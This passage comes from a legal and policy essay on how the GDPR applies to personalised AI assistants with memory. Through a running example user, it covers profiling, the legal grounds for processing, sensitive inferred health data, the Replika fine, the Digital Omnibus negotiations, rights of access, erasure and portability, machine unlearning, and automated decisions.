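| Gemini Personal Intelligence | January 2026, starting in the US | Withheld |
| ChatGPT file library | March 2026 | By May 2026 in the European Economic Area |
| ChatGPT Computer History | 13 August 2026 | 20 August 2026 |
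| Gemini Spark | By September 2026 | Withheld |
| ChatGPT dots, Pro subscribers | 29 September 2026 | Withheld at launch |

Tech.co's *How to Turn On (and Off) ChatGPT’s Newly Available Memory Feature* and The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* report the early gaps in the memory feature's availability, and the Tech.co article also lists Korea as excluded. Computer History lets ChatGPT refer to a user's activity in selected apps and websites, and is off by default everywhere. Dots are agents that continue working between conversations. With permission, Google's agent Spark can use a person's browser, saved passwords and logged-in accounts.

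OpenAI's release notes announce these exclusions without explaining them. The Next Web (2026) reported that Google "gave no reason" for withholding Spark, although European subscribers pay the same prices for the same tiers. Google's page on Personal Intelligence names the excluded places, which now include Nigeria, but gives no reason for excluding them.

Data protection law is an obvious possible explanation, but the pattern doesn't prove it. Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Korea and Nigeria are outside the EU, though they have their own privacy laws, so privacy law could still be the common factor. However, Computer History arrived in Europe after one week, which looks more like a staggered launch than a legal obstacle. Features that operate other companies' software may also raise questions under competition law.

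The June 2025 change is more suggestive. OpenAI automatically gave the upgrade to free users outside Europe who had memory on. In Europe, it showed users a prompt and left the same feature off until they agreed. ChatGPT would therefore have begun drawing on Nora's past conversations only after she accepted, while a free user in Boston with memory on would have had to find the setting and turn it off.

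### When the company is sold

Every control described so far depends on the company that offers it, and that company can fail or change owners. A bankrupt company may sell its assets to pay creditors, and those assets can include its users' stored conversations. When Nora mentioned her diabetes, she had one company's promises but did not know who might hold the transcript later.

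## When personalisation is profiling, and what can make it lawful

A company's duties under the GDPR still apply if it changes its promises about Nora's data, and they also apply to a buyer that takes over her record. The GDPR's definition of profiling covers much of what a personal assistant does, although the Regulation has no special rules for personalisation. Any use of Nora's data, whether or not it counts as profiling, needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6.

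### Three cases under the definition

Under Article 4(4), profiling is automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate personal aspects of a human being, such as health, interests, behaviour or personal preferences. An assistant that works with Nora's account always processes personal data automatically, so it profiles her if it evaluates such aspects of her. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that evaluating someone involves some assessment or judgement about them. A shop that counts its customers by age group, without concluding anything about any of them, is not profiling.

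An assistant might store the note "use bullet points" for Nora. If the system inferred this from her choices, it has analysed her personal preferences, which is profiling. It is not profiling if she typed the instruction into the settings and the system simply follows it, because the system has not evaluated her. The stored words are the same in both cases, so classifying the note requires knowing where it came from.

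A vector of user weights is an easier case. The weights $w_u$ in the formula $w_u \cdot \phi(x,y)$ are estimates of Nora's own tastes, and the system uses them to predict what she will like. They therefore describe her, though the company might argue that the formula scores answers, not people. This is true even if a human reader can't interpret the numbers and most of the estimate comes from other users' data.

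Suppose the assistant infers from Nora's late-night messages that she is feeling low, and softens its tone. It has evaluated her behaviour and possibly her health. This is profiling even if the assistant discards the inference after one reply, because the definition doesn't require a stored profile.

The GDPR allows profiling but requires a legal ground for it, as for any other processing. It is strictest about decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. Changing the length or tone of an answer will rarely have such an effect.

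### Contract

Three of the six grounds in Article 6 could plausibly cover a consumer assistant: contract, legitimate interests and consent. The leading case on all three is Meta v Bundeskartellamt (C-252/21), which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided in July 2023. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had objected to how Facebook combined people's activity on the network with records of their visits to other websites and apps.

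The contract ground allows processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned, and the Court read "necessary" strictly. The company must show that the processing is objectively indispensable to something integral to the service, so that it could not deliver the main thing it promised without it. Processing does not qualify just because it is useful or the terms mention it, and the ground fails if a workable, less intrusive alternative exists.

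A company could argue that it sold Nora a personal assistant, which has to remember her to be personal. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, gave this argument some support in its 2019 guidelines on online services. It accepted that personalised content can be an intrinsic and expected part of some services, depending on how the company promotes the service and whether the service could work without personalisation.

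The Court's view of Facebook counts against relying on contract. It accepted that personalised content was useful to users but did not think it was necessary, because the network could offer an equivalent service without it. ChatGPT still works when a user turns memory off, which suggests that memory is not indispensable to an assistant either, and the trials in which extra memory barely changed satisfaction suggest the same. Contract is therefore a good ground for following an instruction Nora has given, such as to use bullet points, but a weak one for working out her tastes from her behaviour. A diary app whose whole purpose is to remind its owner of past entries would have a stronger case.

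Regulators have also disagreed about what this ground covers. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large American technology companies in the EU, was at first willing to accept contract as a ground for Facebook's personalised advertising. The EDPB overruled it, and in January 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta a total of €390 million over Facebook and Instagram.

### Legitimate interests

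A company can rely on legitimate interests if it or somebody else has a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the rights and interests of the person concerned do not outweigh it. The Court confirmed in 2024 that an ordinary commercial interest can qualify, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had passed its members' details to sponsors. Disputes are usually about the other two conditions.

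The best argument for this ground is that personalisation can intrude very little. The company uses only what Nora did inside its own product, to make that product suit her, and she would probably expect an assistant to remember that she likes short answers. Facebook, by contrast, drew on records from across the internet to sell advertising.

But people confide in an assistant, and they may expect it to remember much less than it can infer. In the Facebook case, the Court found that users of a free network could not reasonably expect personalised advertising without their consent, and it worried that such extensive processing could make people feel constantly watched. An assistant may hold less data than Facebook, but that data is often more intimate. Necessity is also hard to show, because the company could ask Nora whether she prefers short answers. Asking would intrude less than searching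 through 20 conversations and, for a matter of style, would probably work just as well. Legitimate interests could reasonably cover user weights that the system learns from comparisons Nora knowingly made, but the argument gets weaker as the system starts to infer traits she never meant to reveal.

### Consent

Valid consent is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The Court held that even a dominant company can obtain valid consent, but users must be able to refuse each kind of processing that the contract doesn't require and still use the service. If necessary, the company must offer them an equivalent version without that processing, for which it may charge an appropriate fee.

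An assistant can meet these conditions more easily than a social network can. If memory stays off until Nora turns it on, she has a real choice and loses little by refusing. OpenAI's June 2025 prompt to free users in Europe worked roughly like this.

Consent must be informed, but Nora can't know what the system will infer from conversations she hasn't had yet. Her agreement to let an assistant remember things about her hardly covers estimating her mood. The company could ask again before each new kind of inference, but people who see too many requests stop reading them. Nora also can't consent on behalf of her sister, whose divorce she has been discussing with the assistant.

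### Training on Nora's choices is another purpose

Giving Nora better answers and training shared features on her choices are different purposes, even if both use the same 15 comparisons. Article 5(1)(b) requires a company to collect data for specified purposes and forbids later uses incompatible with those purposes. A company that plans to do both from the start needs a legal basis for each.

Contract is unlikely to cover the training, because the assistant can give Nora short answers without using her choices to predict a stranger's. The EDPB's 2019 guidelines also generally reject contract as a ground for improving a service. Legitimate interests are a more promising ground. In the Facebook case, the Court accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh users' rights when the processing was so extensive. In May 2025, after a preliminary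 review, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted Meta's legitimate interest and refused to stop it from training AI on posts that adults had made public on Facebook and Instagram. Nora's conversations were never public, so she would have a stronger objection than the people who wrote those posts. Her objection to the use of her comparisons would be weaker if the company kept only the differences in length and formality, because these reveal very little.

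If all users accepted personalised answers but refused to let the company train on their choices, the company would have no shared features on which to place anyone from a small dataset. It might therefore want to require users to contribute data in order to get personalised answers. But under Article 7(4), making a service conditional on consent to processing that the service doesn't need counts against treating that consent as freely given.

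### Whether a tiny dataset is a minimal one

The data minimisation principle in Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. In Schrems v Meta (C-446/21), decided in October 2024, the Court held that this principle bars a social network from pooling everything it has obtained about a person, on its own platform and elsewhere, and using it for targeted advertising with no time limit and no distinction between types of data. An assistant's purpose is different, but the same reasoning makes it hard to justify keeping every conversation indefinitely because something in it might one day improve an answer.

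Data minimisation limits personal data to what its purpose requires, so a company with only 15 comparisons and 20 conversations doesn't automatically comply. To learn that Nora likes short answers, the system needs the lengths of the answers she chose and rejected. It doesn't need their topics, let alone the conversation in which she mentioned diabetes.

The amount of information is also a poor guide to its sensitivity. Whether Nora has diabetes is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most one bit, the same limit as a single choice between two answers. She could reveal it without naming the illness, by asking how to adjust her insulin before a swim and later what to eat when her blood sugar drops. Those two messages would leave little doubt that she has diabetes, while all 15 comparisons leave her taste for formality largely unknown.

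Nora's dataset also looks tiny only because it leaves out the choices of everyone who helped train the shared features, and minimisation applies to their data too. The bound that Barreto and colleagues derived is tightest when each judgment comes from a new person, so a company with a fixed budget can learn shared features while taking very little from each contributor.

The data must also be adequate for its purpose. Fifteen choices about length may be adequate for deciding how long Nora's answers should be, but not for deciding whether she is anxious. The company can't fix this by collecting more data about her unless it already has a legal ground for judging her anxiety.

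One practical way to minimise data is to fit Nora's weights and then delete her comparisons. If the developer later retrains the shared features, the old weights will no longer work with them, and the system will have to question her again. When the weights only cover style preferences, a few more questions are a minor inconvenience.

### When an inference is accurate enough

Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for their purpose. The Court explained the importance of purpose in Nowak, a 2017 case under the GDPR's predecessor. A trainee accountant had asked to see his examination script, and the Court said his wrong answers were not inaccurate data, because they correctly showed what he knew at the time. Similarly, "believes a juice week clears toxins"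 is an accurate record of Nora's belief until she changes her mind.

Inferences are more difficult. With 15 comparisons covering five features, a weight can easily have the wrong sign. The company could argue that the weight is still an accurate estimate because it correctly reflects the limited evidence. That defence is fair if the system stores the uncertainty with the estimate and takes it into account. It fails if the system records a weak preference in a written profile as "dislikes formal language", because that is a statement of fact about Nora and may be false. It also fails for the overgeneralised statements that human annotators found when models extracted facts about users from real conversations.

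Which steps are reasonable depends on the harm a mistake could cause. If the system misjudges how formal Nora wants her emails to be, she gets an irritating draft. If it wrongly records that she doesn't have diabetes, she could get dangerous advice.

### Sensitive data that nobody stated

Article 9 prohibits processing special category data unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is the exception most likely to fit a consumer assistant, and contract and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. A company that stores the fact that Nora has diabetes needs both an Article 9 exception and a ground under Article 6.

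The prohibition also covers what data reveal indirectly. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests. The country's ethics commission published parts of these declarations online, including details of spouses and partners. Readers can deduce a person's sexual orientation from a partner's name, and the Court held that publishing such information counts as processing special category data. In the Facebook case a year later, the Court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct or the company was looking for it.

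Nora's questions about insulin are therefore health data, although she never named her illness. An inferred low mood is harder to classify. Health data include data about mental health, so "may be depressed" would count even if the system were wrong. "Sounded tired on Tuesday" probably would not, because everybody has bad days and the note reveals almost nothing about her health. But a month of such notes, made every night, would be close to a symptom diary.

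Taken literally, this approach could cover almost any long conversation, since a request for recipes may hint at a religion and a question about knee supports may hint at an injury. The Court has not settled how strong the hint must be, but it seems to have set the threshold low. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, it treated customers' medicine orders as health data even though some of the medicine might have been for someone else. A company can reduce the problem by not drawing inferences it doesn't need, but under the Facebook judgment the problem remains even if the company had no interest in the sensitive facts.

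Explicit consent requires an express statement that covers a particular use. Nora mentioned her diabetes to get an answer to one question and said nothing about storing the fact or training on it, so she did not explicitly consent to either. Article 9 also has an exception for data that a person has manifestly made public, but a private conversation does not meet it. Schrems had spoken about his sexual orientation at a public event, and the Court still held that this did not entitle Facebook to use other data about his orientation for advertising.

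When the subject comes up, the assistant could ask Nora whether she wants it to remember her diabetes for future health questions. This would interrupt her once, but it would serve her better than refusing to store any health data, because the assistant might then fail to warn her about juice.

### The Replika decision

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has applied some of these rules to Replika, a chatbot that users can set up as a friend, partner or mentor. Its American maker, Luka, promoted it as a way to improve users' mood. In February 2023, the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In April 2025, it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal ground for its processing at the time of the 2023 order and that its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka also had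 no system for checking users' ages, although it said it excluded minors.

The decision offers limited guidance on personalisation. Luka lost because it had not properly matched its uses of users' data to any legal ground, so the Garante did not need to decide which ground could cover a companion that adapts to its user's moods. The Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the underlying model, which fits the distinction between serving users and training on their data.

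### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU may soon amend several of these rules. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, responded in February with *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026). The Council of member states agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026.

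| Subject | Commission's proposal | EDPB and EDPS | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person | Keep the present definition | Keep the definition, but add a rule on pseudonymised data |
| Legitimate interests for AI | New Article 88c | Unnecessary; if kept, state the three conditions | New Article 88bis |
| Incidental sensitive data in AI | New exception | Accept, but exclude what users type into a deployed system | Accept, with further safeguards |
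| Automated decisions | List of permitted cases | Keep the prohibition, with exceptions | First draft dropped the change |
| Requests to see one's data | Treat use for purposes other than data protection as abuse | Require an abusive intention | Make unfounded or excessive requests easier to refuse |

In pseudonymised data, a code replaces names and other identifying details. Suppose the company sends Nora's user weights to an outside laboratory under a random number, and the laboratory has no realistic way to find out who she is. Under the Commission's definition, the weights would not be personal data for the laboratory, and would not become so merely because it might later pass them to somebody who could identify her. The EDPB and EDPS object that this last point contradicts the Court, which has held that when data might be passed to somebody who could identify the person, they are personal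 for that recipient and, indirectly, for whoever supplied them.

According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council kept the existing definition, which member states had defended since February. But some of the Commission's idea returns in a new Article 25a, which KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes in detail. The weights would still not be personal data for a laboratory that couldn't identify Nora, but passing them to someone who could identify her would again count as processing personal data. The GDPR would always apply to a contractor working on the company's behalf. It would also apply to the company itself under either version, because the company knows whose account the weights belong to.

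The argument over AI training has been fiercer, and the Council has reversed its position. In April 2026, its draft explicitly opposed a new article on legitimate interests for AI, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A later draft mentioned the idea only in a recital, part of the explanatory text before a law's binding articles. In September, the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) complained that this did not give businesses enough certainty. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that a special rule for AI would end the GDPR's neutrality between technologies (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The October text nevertheless restored the article, now numbered 88bis, which would allow companies to rely on legitimate interests when they develop or operate an AI system.

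The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that this would make processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. Schrems, who founded the group, calls it "digital expropriation". noyb points out that the article would cover data about people who have never been customers of an AI company, including chats and posts they wrote decades ago. On KIberblick's less drastic reading, the company must still weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, because the article refers to Article 6(1)(f).

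KIberblick's reading fits the article better, since an article that refers to a legal ground with three conditions also includes those conditions. On that reading, the article changes little. The EDPB and EDPS made the same point about the Commission's version, because the EDPB had already accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that companies can sometimes rely on legitimate interests for AI. noyb's fear still has some basis, because courts often assume that a new article is meant to change something, and they could take this one as a sign that the interests of AI companies should usually prevail.

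noyb has a stronger point about safeguards. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object. The Council instead refers to the existing right in Article 21, which a company can often override if it shows compelling reasons. noyb adds that this right would apply even if the new article didn't mention it. That may not be entirely fair, because KIberblick reports that the right would apply to AI processing on any legal ground, which would widen it.

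The word "operate" in Article 88bis may be the important one for personalisation. A memory system that infers Nora's tastes is part of an AI system in operation, so a company could cite the article for personalising her answers without asking her, as well as for training on her choices. The EDPB and EDPS asked lawmakers to define "operation", which neither the GDPR nor the AI Act defines.

The exception for sensitive data would probably not cover Nora's diabetes, because a memory system stores "has diabetes" deliberately, as useful information. The exception is meant for special category data that end up in an AI system's data by accident. Under the Council's text, a company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's answers and away from third parties. The EDPB and EDPS also want the law to make clear that the exception doesn't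 extend to sensitive data that a deployed system collects through users' prompts.

The Commission wants to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which companies may make them. A company could also treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The EDPB and EDPS want to keep the Court's interpretation that the current article prohibits such decisions even if nobody invokes it. The Council's first draft removed the Commission's restructuring, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. These changes could matter if an insurer used Nora's profile to decide whether to cover her, but they would not affect the length of the answers Nora gets.

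The Commission's change to access requests could affect research on memory, because it would let companies refuse requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right of access by using it for purposes other than data protection. Dash and colleagues studied data that 80 ChatGPT users had obtained and donated, and those users might have been refused under this change. The EDPB and EDPS reply that the Court allows people to request their data for other purposes and without giving a reason. They would count a request as abusive only if the person had an abusive intention, such as an evident wish to harm the company. The Council also backed changes to the handling of "unfounded or excessive" requests and lighter information duties in some low-risk situations, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

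The Commission's version of those lighter duties would excuse some companies from explaining their processing if their activity is not "data-intensive". The EDPB and EDPS consider the phrase ambiguous, because it could refer to the quantity or the quality of data. A company that holds little data about each user might try to exploit that ambiguity, even if the data includes information about an illness.

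### Where the negotiations stand

None of these changes is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb lists Germany as a supporter of the AI provision. Both could be right, because the vote was on the whole package and Germany's reported complaints were about trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

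The European Parliament has not adopted a position, and its two lead negotiators disagree about the aim. Ströbele Romero quotes the social democrat Marina Kaljurand as ruling out any compromise on data protection, and Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, as calling for real deregulation. A draft report would strengthen privacy protections and undo some of the proposed relief for companies, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. Other members have since tabled more than 1,500 amendments to the negotiators' first draft. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can't begin negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission until it does.

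## The user's rights over the profile

Whatever happens to the Digital Omnibus, the GDPR already gives Nora rights over what the assistant has learned about her. She can see her data, correct it, have it deleted, take it elsewhere and object to its use. A company normally has one month to respond to a request, or up to three if it is complex, and usually can't charge her.

These rights are easiest to apply to records that a person can read, such as a customer file or a written profile. They are harder to apply to user weights, an adapter, or whatever the user's choices contributed to the shared features. The table shows what each right would probably require. Most of the entries extend general rules to new cases, because the Court of Justice has not yet applied these articles to user weights or adapters.

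| Right | Text notes | User weights | Adapter | Trace in shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of every note | The numbers, with an explanation of each | An account of what it learned from and what it changes | Usually just the data she contributed |
| Correction (16) | Edit the sentence | Change the number or fit it again | Retrain on corrected data | Correct the data before the next training run |
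| Erasure (17) | Delete the note and its copies | Delete, or fit again without the data | Discard, or retrain without the data | Depends on whether the model is anonymous |
| Portability (20) | What she stated, not what the system inferred | Her comparisons, not the weights | Her own texts, not the adapter | Nothing beyond her own data |
| Objection (21) | Stop using the notes | Use an average user's weights | Switch it off | Leave her data out of further training |

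### Seeing the profile

When a company collects data from Nora herself, Article 13 requires it to tell her why it wants the data, on what legal ground, how long it will keep them and who will receive them. Article 14 requires similar information about data from other sources. In a November 2024 case about Hungarian Covid certificates (C-169/23), the Court read Article 14 as covering data that a company generates itself. This includes the note "interested in natural remedies", which the system inferred. The company must therefore tell Nora that it infers her interests, normally within a month, unless she already knows. The notice can be general, so she may have to request the note itself under Article 15.

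Article 15 entitles the user to a copy of her data. In May 2023 (C-487/21), the Court held that this copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data. ChatGPT's memory summary, which OpenAI says may leave things out, would not satisfy a formal request. An export that omits memory entries the company still holds would not satisfy one either.

An accurate copy of a profile can still be unintelligible. Nora can understand "brevity 1.2, formality −0.4" once somebody explains the scale. But features learned by a neural network may have no names, and the company would have to show her what each one does, perhaps with pairs of answers that differ mainly on that feature. An adapter is even harder to explain, because Nora couldn't interpret its eight megabytes of parameters. She could see roughly what it had learned by comparing answers to the same question with and without it.

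### Correcting it

Article 16 lets Nora have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement of her own. If she stops believing that juice clears toxins, the company can replace the note. If she once asked about gluten on her mother's behalf and the system recorded "avoids gluten", she can have that corrected.

A wrong user weight is harder to correct. In the earlier example of an unusual user, Nora's true weight for long answers was −0.5, but the system estimated 0.34 because most other people liked length. Suppose she complains and the company sets the weight to −0.5 by hand. The weight will return to 0.34 the next time the system fits it, because her complaint isn't among the comparisons. If the company instead treats the complaint as evidence, the complaint must count for more than 13 further comparisons about length just to make the estimate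 negative. The simplest lasting correction is to set the weight to the value she gave and exclude it from later fitting.

### Following one fact through the system

Nora now asks the company to delete its record that she has diabetes. Article 17 entitles her to this if, for example, the company no longer needs the data, she withdraws the consent the company relied on, or the processing was unlawful. If the company stored her remark without the explicit consent that health data require, the processing was probably unlawful. If she did consent, she can withdraw that consent.

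The fact that Nora has diabetes came from a conversation. Deleting the message in which she wrote "diabetes" isn't enough if her questions about insulin remain, and a search for the word would miss them. The company has to search by meaning, which will produce some errors, or let Nora review the likely passages herself.

A memory system saved the note "has diabetes" about a user. The company has to delete the note, the conversation and any summary made from them, or the fact can come back. The same is true of ChatGPT's memory.

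Derived notes are harder to find. "Checks blood sugar before swimming" plainly reveals diabetes, but "Prefers recipes with little sugar" could describe many people. The company should still delete the second note if the system inferred it from the user's diabetes. It can tell only if each note links to the messages and notes it came from, much as each of GitHub's Copilot memories points to the code that supports it. With these links, deleting the original message can also delete everything derived from it.

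Copies may also exist in other tools. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), a note from France's data protection authority (CNIL) and its council on AI and digital affairs (CIANum), gives the example of a user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an AI agent. The user may struggle to make sure that the data are also gone from all of the agent's memories, and whatever remains can influence later tasks. If the company has passed the data to other organisations, Article 19 requires it to tell them about the deletion, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

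Her user weights are easy to update. If one of her 15 comparisons involved a question about diabetes, the company can drop it and refit the five weights to the other 14 almost instantly. As long as the shared features stay fixed, the new weights are exactly those the system would have learned without that comparison. The company should discard any adapter trained on her conversations and, if she still wants one, train another on the conversations that remain.

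Even then, the system could infer the illness again from her next question about insulin. A standing instruction not to record diabetes would reveal that she has it. An instruction to store nothing about her health would avoid this, but it would also block health facts she might want the assistant to remember.

Deletion also removes the assistant's reason to warn her about juice. A company can reduce the resulting risk without keeping the record by having the assistant warn everyone who asks about a juice week that it can be dangerous for people with diabetes.

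Nora may want the company to keep the evidence. If the assistant's encouragement put her in hospital, the note would help her claim against the company. Article 18 lets her ask the company to stop using the data but keep it for her claim. The company can also refuse to erase data it needs to defend against a legal claim.

### When a trained model is anonymous

The shared model may also contain Nora's personal data if the company trained it on her data. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so the right to erasure applies to the model only if it contains personal data. At the Irish authority's request, the EDPB (2024) explained in Opinion 28/2024 how to decide this. It rejected the idea that training always turns personal data into anonymous parameters, and asked national authorities to judge each model separately.

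A model counts as anonymous if it is insignificantly likely that somebody could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, including by statistical methods, and insignificantly likely that queries would produce such data, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, they should also allow for unintended reuse or disclosure of the model. A company therefore can't rely entirely on keeping its model secret.

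This test would probably give different results for two kinds of shared model. In a system like LoRe, with five shared features and a 4,096-number embedding, the shared matrix has 20,480 numbers. If those numbers were learned from thousands of people's choices about style, it is hard to see how anyone could recover Nora's illness from them. But a language model that the company trained further on whole conversations may have memorised a distinctive passage and could repeat it to a stranger. France's data protection authority, the CNIL (2025), likewise expects that the GDPR will often apply to models trained on personal data, because they can memorise it.

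Factorised training also produces a set of weights for each person in the training data. Those weights describe individuals, so a company can call its shared features anonymous only if it separates them from the weights and makes sure that nobody can reconstruct the weights from the features.

According to Dastra, a vendor of compliance software, the EDPB's more recent work on anonymisation relies on three criteria: nobody should be able to single a person out, link records about them or infer information about them. The last is the hardest for a personalised system to meet, because its purpose is to infer things about people from little evidence. But a shared model that predicts the tastes of anybody who supplies 15 choices doesn't necessarily disclose anything about the people it learned from. The prediction depends on the new user's own data, and it would hardly change if one earlier contributor's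 data had been left out.

A company may also lose a model that it trained unlawfully. Under the Opinion, authorities can order the company to delete the unlawfully processed training data. If that isn't possible, they can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate.

### What removal methods can show

If the shared model isn't anonymous, the company needs a way to remove Nora's data from it. Retraining from scratch without her data gives the clearest result, but for a large model this takes a disproportionate amount of computation for one person's request. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to reduce that computation by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their outputs. With 20 equal parts, deleting one person's record means retraining one model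 on about 5% of the data. However, each model also learns from only 5% of the data, which can make it less accurate. The company must also divide the data before training, so it can't apply this method to an existing model that was trained without that division.

Other methods adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material. They need much less computation, but it is hard to tell whether they have removed the material or only hidden it. *Does Your LLM Truly Unlearn?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by storing the treated models' parameters less precisely, a routine way to save memory. Models treated with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at four bits per parameter. A model that doesn't mention Nora's diabetes in a test may therefore still retain that information.

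Inspecting a model's parameters can't prove that a company removed a record either. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that training with a record and training without it can lead to the same parameters. An auditor therefore has to check the procedure, including what data went into the new training run and whether the company replaced every copy of the old model.

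Many companies will prefer a filter that blocks answers about a particular person. A filter can reduce the chance that a query produces Nora's data, but the data stay in the parameters, where somebody who obtained the model could still extract them. A filter alone therefore addresses only half of the EDPB's test. It may also need a list of the people and facts to block, which creates a new record of what those people wanted deleted.

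The law doesn't settle how much work a company must do to delete one person's data. Article 17 has no general exception for expensive deletions, but a court may be reluctant to order a company to rebuild a large model because of one sentence. For most personalised assistants, the company can avoid the dispute by keeping conversations out of shared training and learning only from differences in style.

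### Objecting to the profile

Nora may want the company to stop using her data without deleting it. Under Article 21, she can object to processing based on legitimate interests, including profiling, for reasons specific to her situation. The company must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests. It would struggle to show such grounds for guessing how formal she likes her answers. Preventing fraud might qualify, but that requires different data.

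A user can object to profiling for direct marketing without giving a reason, and the company can't override her objection. An assistant that used her interest in natural remedies to advertise supplements would have to stop as soon as she objected.

If the company relies on consent instead, she can withdraw it. In either case, the company can switch off her adapter. For the shared features, an objection or a withdrawal keeps her comparisons out of the next training run but doesn't undo a lawful earlier one. To have her data removed from the existing model, she must rely on Article 17, which again raises the question of whether the model is anonymous.

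### Taking the profile to another assistant

Article 20 lets Nora receive her data in a structured, machine-readable format and take them to another company. It covers only data that she "provided", and only if the company processes them by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. A company that relies on legitimate interests for its memory feature therefore has no duty under Article 20 to make the data portable, even if a competitor with an identical feature has that duty because it asked for consent.

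In guidelines revised in 2017, Europe's data protection authorities interpret "provided" broadly. The word covers data a company observes when somebody uses its service, such as a search history or the heart rate recorded by a fitness tracker, but not what the company infers or derives from those data. Nora's messages, her custom instructions and her 15 choices are therefore portable. The inference "Interested in natural remedies" and her user weights are not, although she can still get a copy of them under Article 15.

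The exclusion does her limited harm, because a weight of 1.2 for brevity is meaningful only for one company's shared features, and a competitor's features will differ. Her comparisons are more useful, because any company can fit its own weights to them. They would have to include the text of both answers, since a record that she picked A over B is useless without it.

Memory import tools now go beyond what Article 20 requires. In March 2026, Google launched a feature that imports memories from other assistants into Gemini. The user copies a prompt into the old assistant, which summarizes what it has stored. The user then pastes the summary into Gemini. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes Google's demonstration, in which the pasted text was a "User Onboarding Memory Log". Gaertner points out that such a log contains a system's inferences about what a person meant as well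 as what the person said.

This makes moving easy, but the old assistant chooses what to include. It might leave out half its notes or add a plausible mistake, and Nora couldn't tell without a full copy of the notes to compare with the summary. The summary also doesn't show where each statement came from. If the old assistant had wrongly inferred that she was vegetarian, Gemini would receive "is vegetarian" from Nora's own account, as though she had typed it.

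The inference may change legal status when Nora moves it to Gemini. While the old company held it, it was derived data, which Article 20 does not cover. By pasting it into Gemini, she provides it to Google in the ordinary sense of the word, so she has a good argument that she can take it with her if she leaves. No court appears to have ruled on this.

Importing also complicates deletion. If the log Nora pastes mentions her diabetes, deleting the note at the old company leaves Google's copy in place. The old company would have no duty to tell Google about the deletion, because Nora, not the company, disclosed the data to Google. She has to send Google a separate request. It would be better for her to read the log before pasting it and remove anything the new assistant doesn't need.

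### When an output is a decision

Unlike these rights over the data, Article 22 limits what a company can do with the data. It prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

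In SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only prepared the score and that the bank had made the decision. Under that reading, people would have less legal protection, because Article 22 wouldn't apply to the agency and the bank couldn't explain how the agency had reached the score.

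Article 22 does not cover suggesting a recipe to Nora, because she can ignore the suggestion and her legal position and prospects stay the same. A recipe full of sugar could hurt her, but the GDPR's remedy for that is in its rules on accuracy.

Whether Article 22 applies to filtering job offers is less clear. Suppose Nora asks for suitable vacancies and the assistant shows her 28 of the 40 it finds. She decides where to apply, so arguably a human makes the decision, but she can't judge the 12 she never sees, and losing access to jobs can affect her at least as much as being refused a loan. The case for applying Article 22 is weaker if the assistant tells her it has hidden 12 and lets her open the full list. It is much stronger if the assistant scores Nora for an employer who rejects people with low scores. That closely resembles SCHUFA, and the company behind the assistant would be making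 the decision along with the employer.

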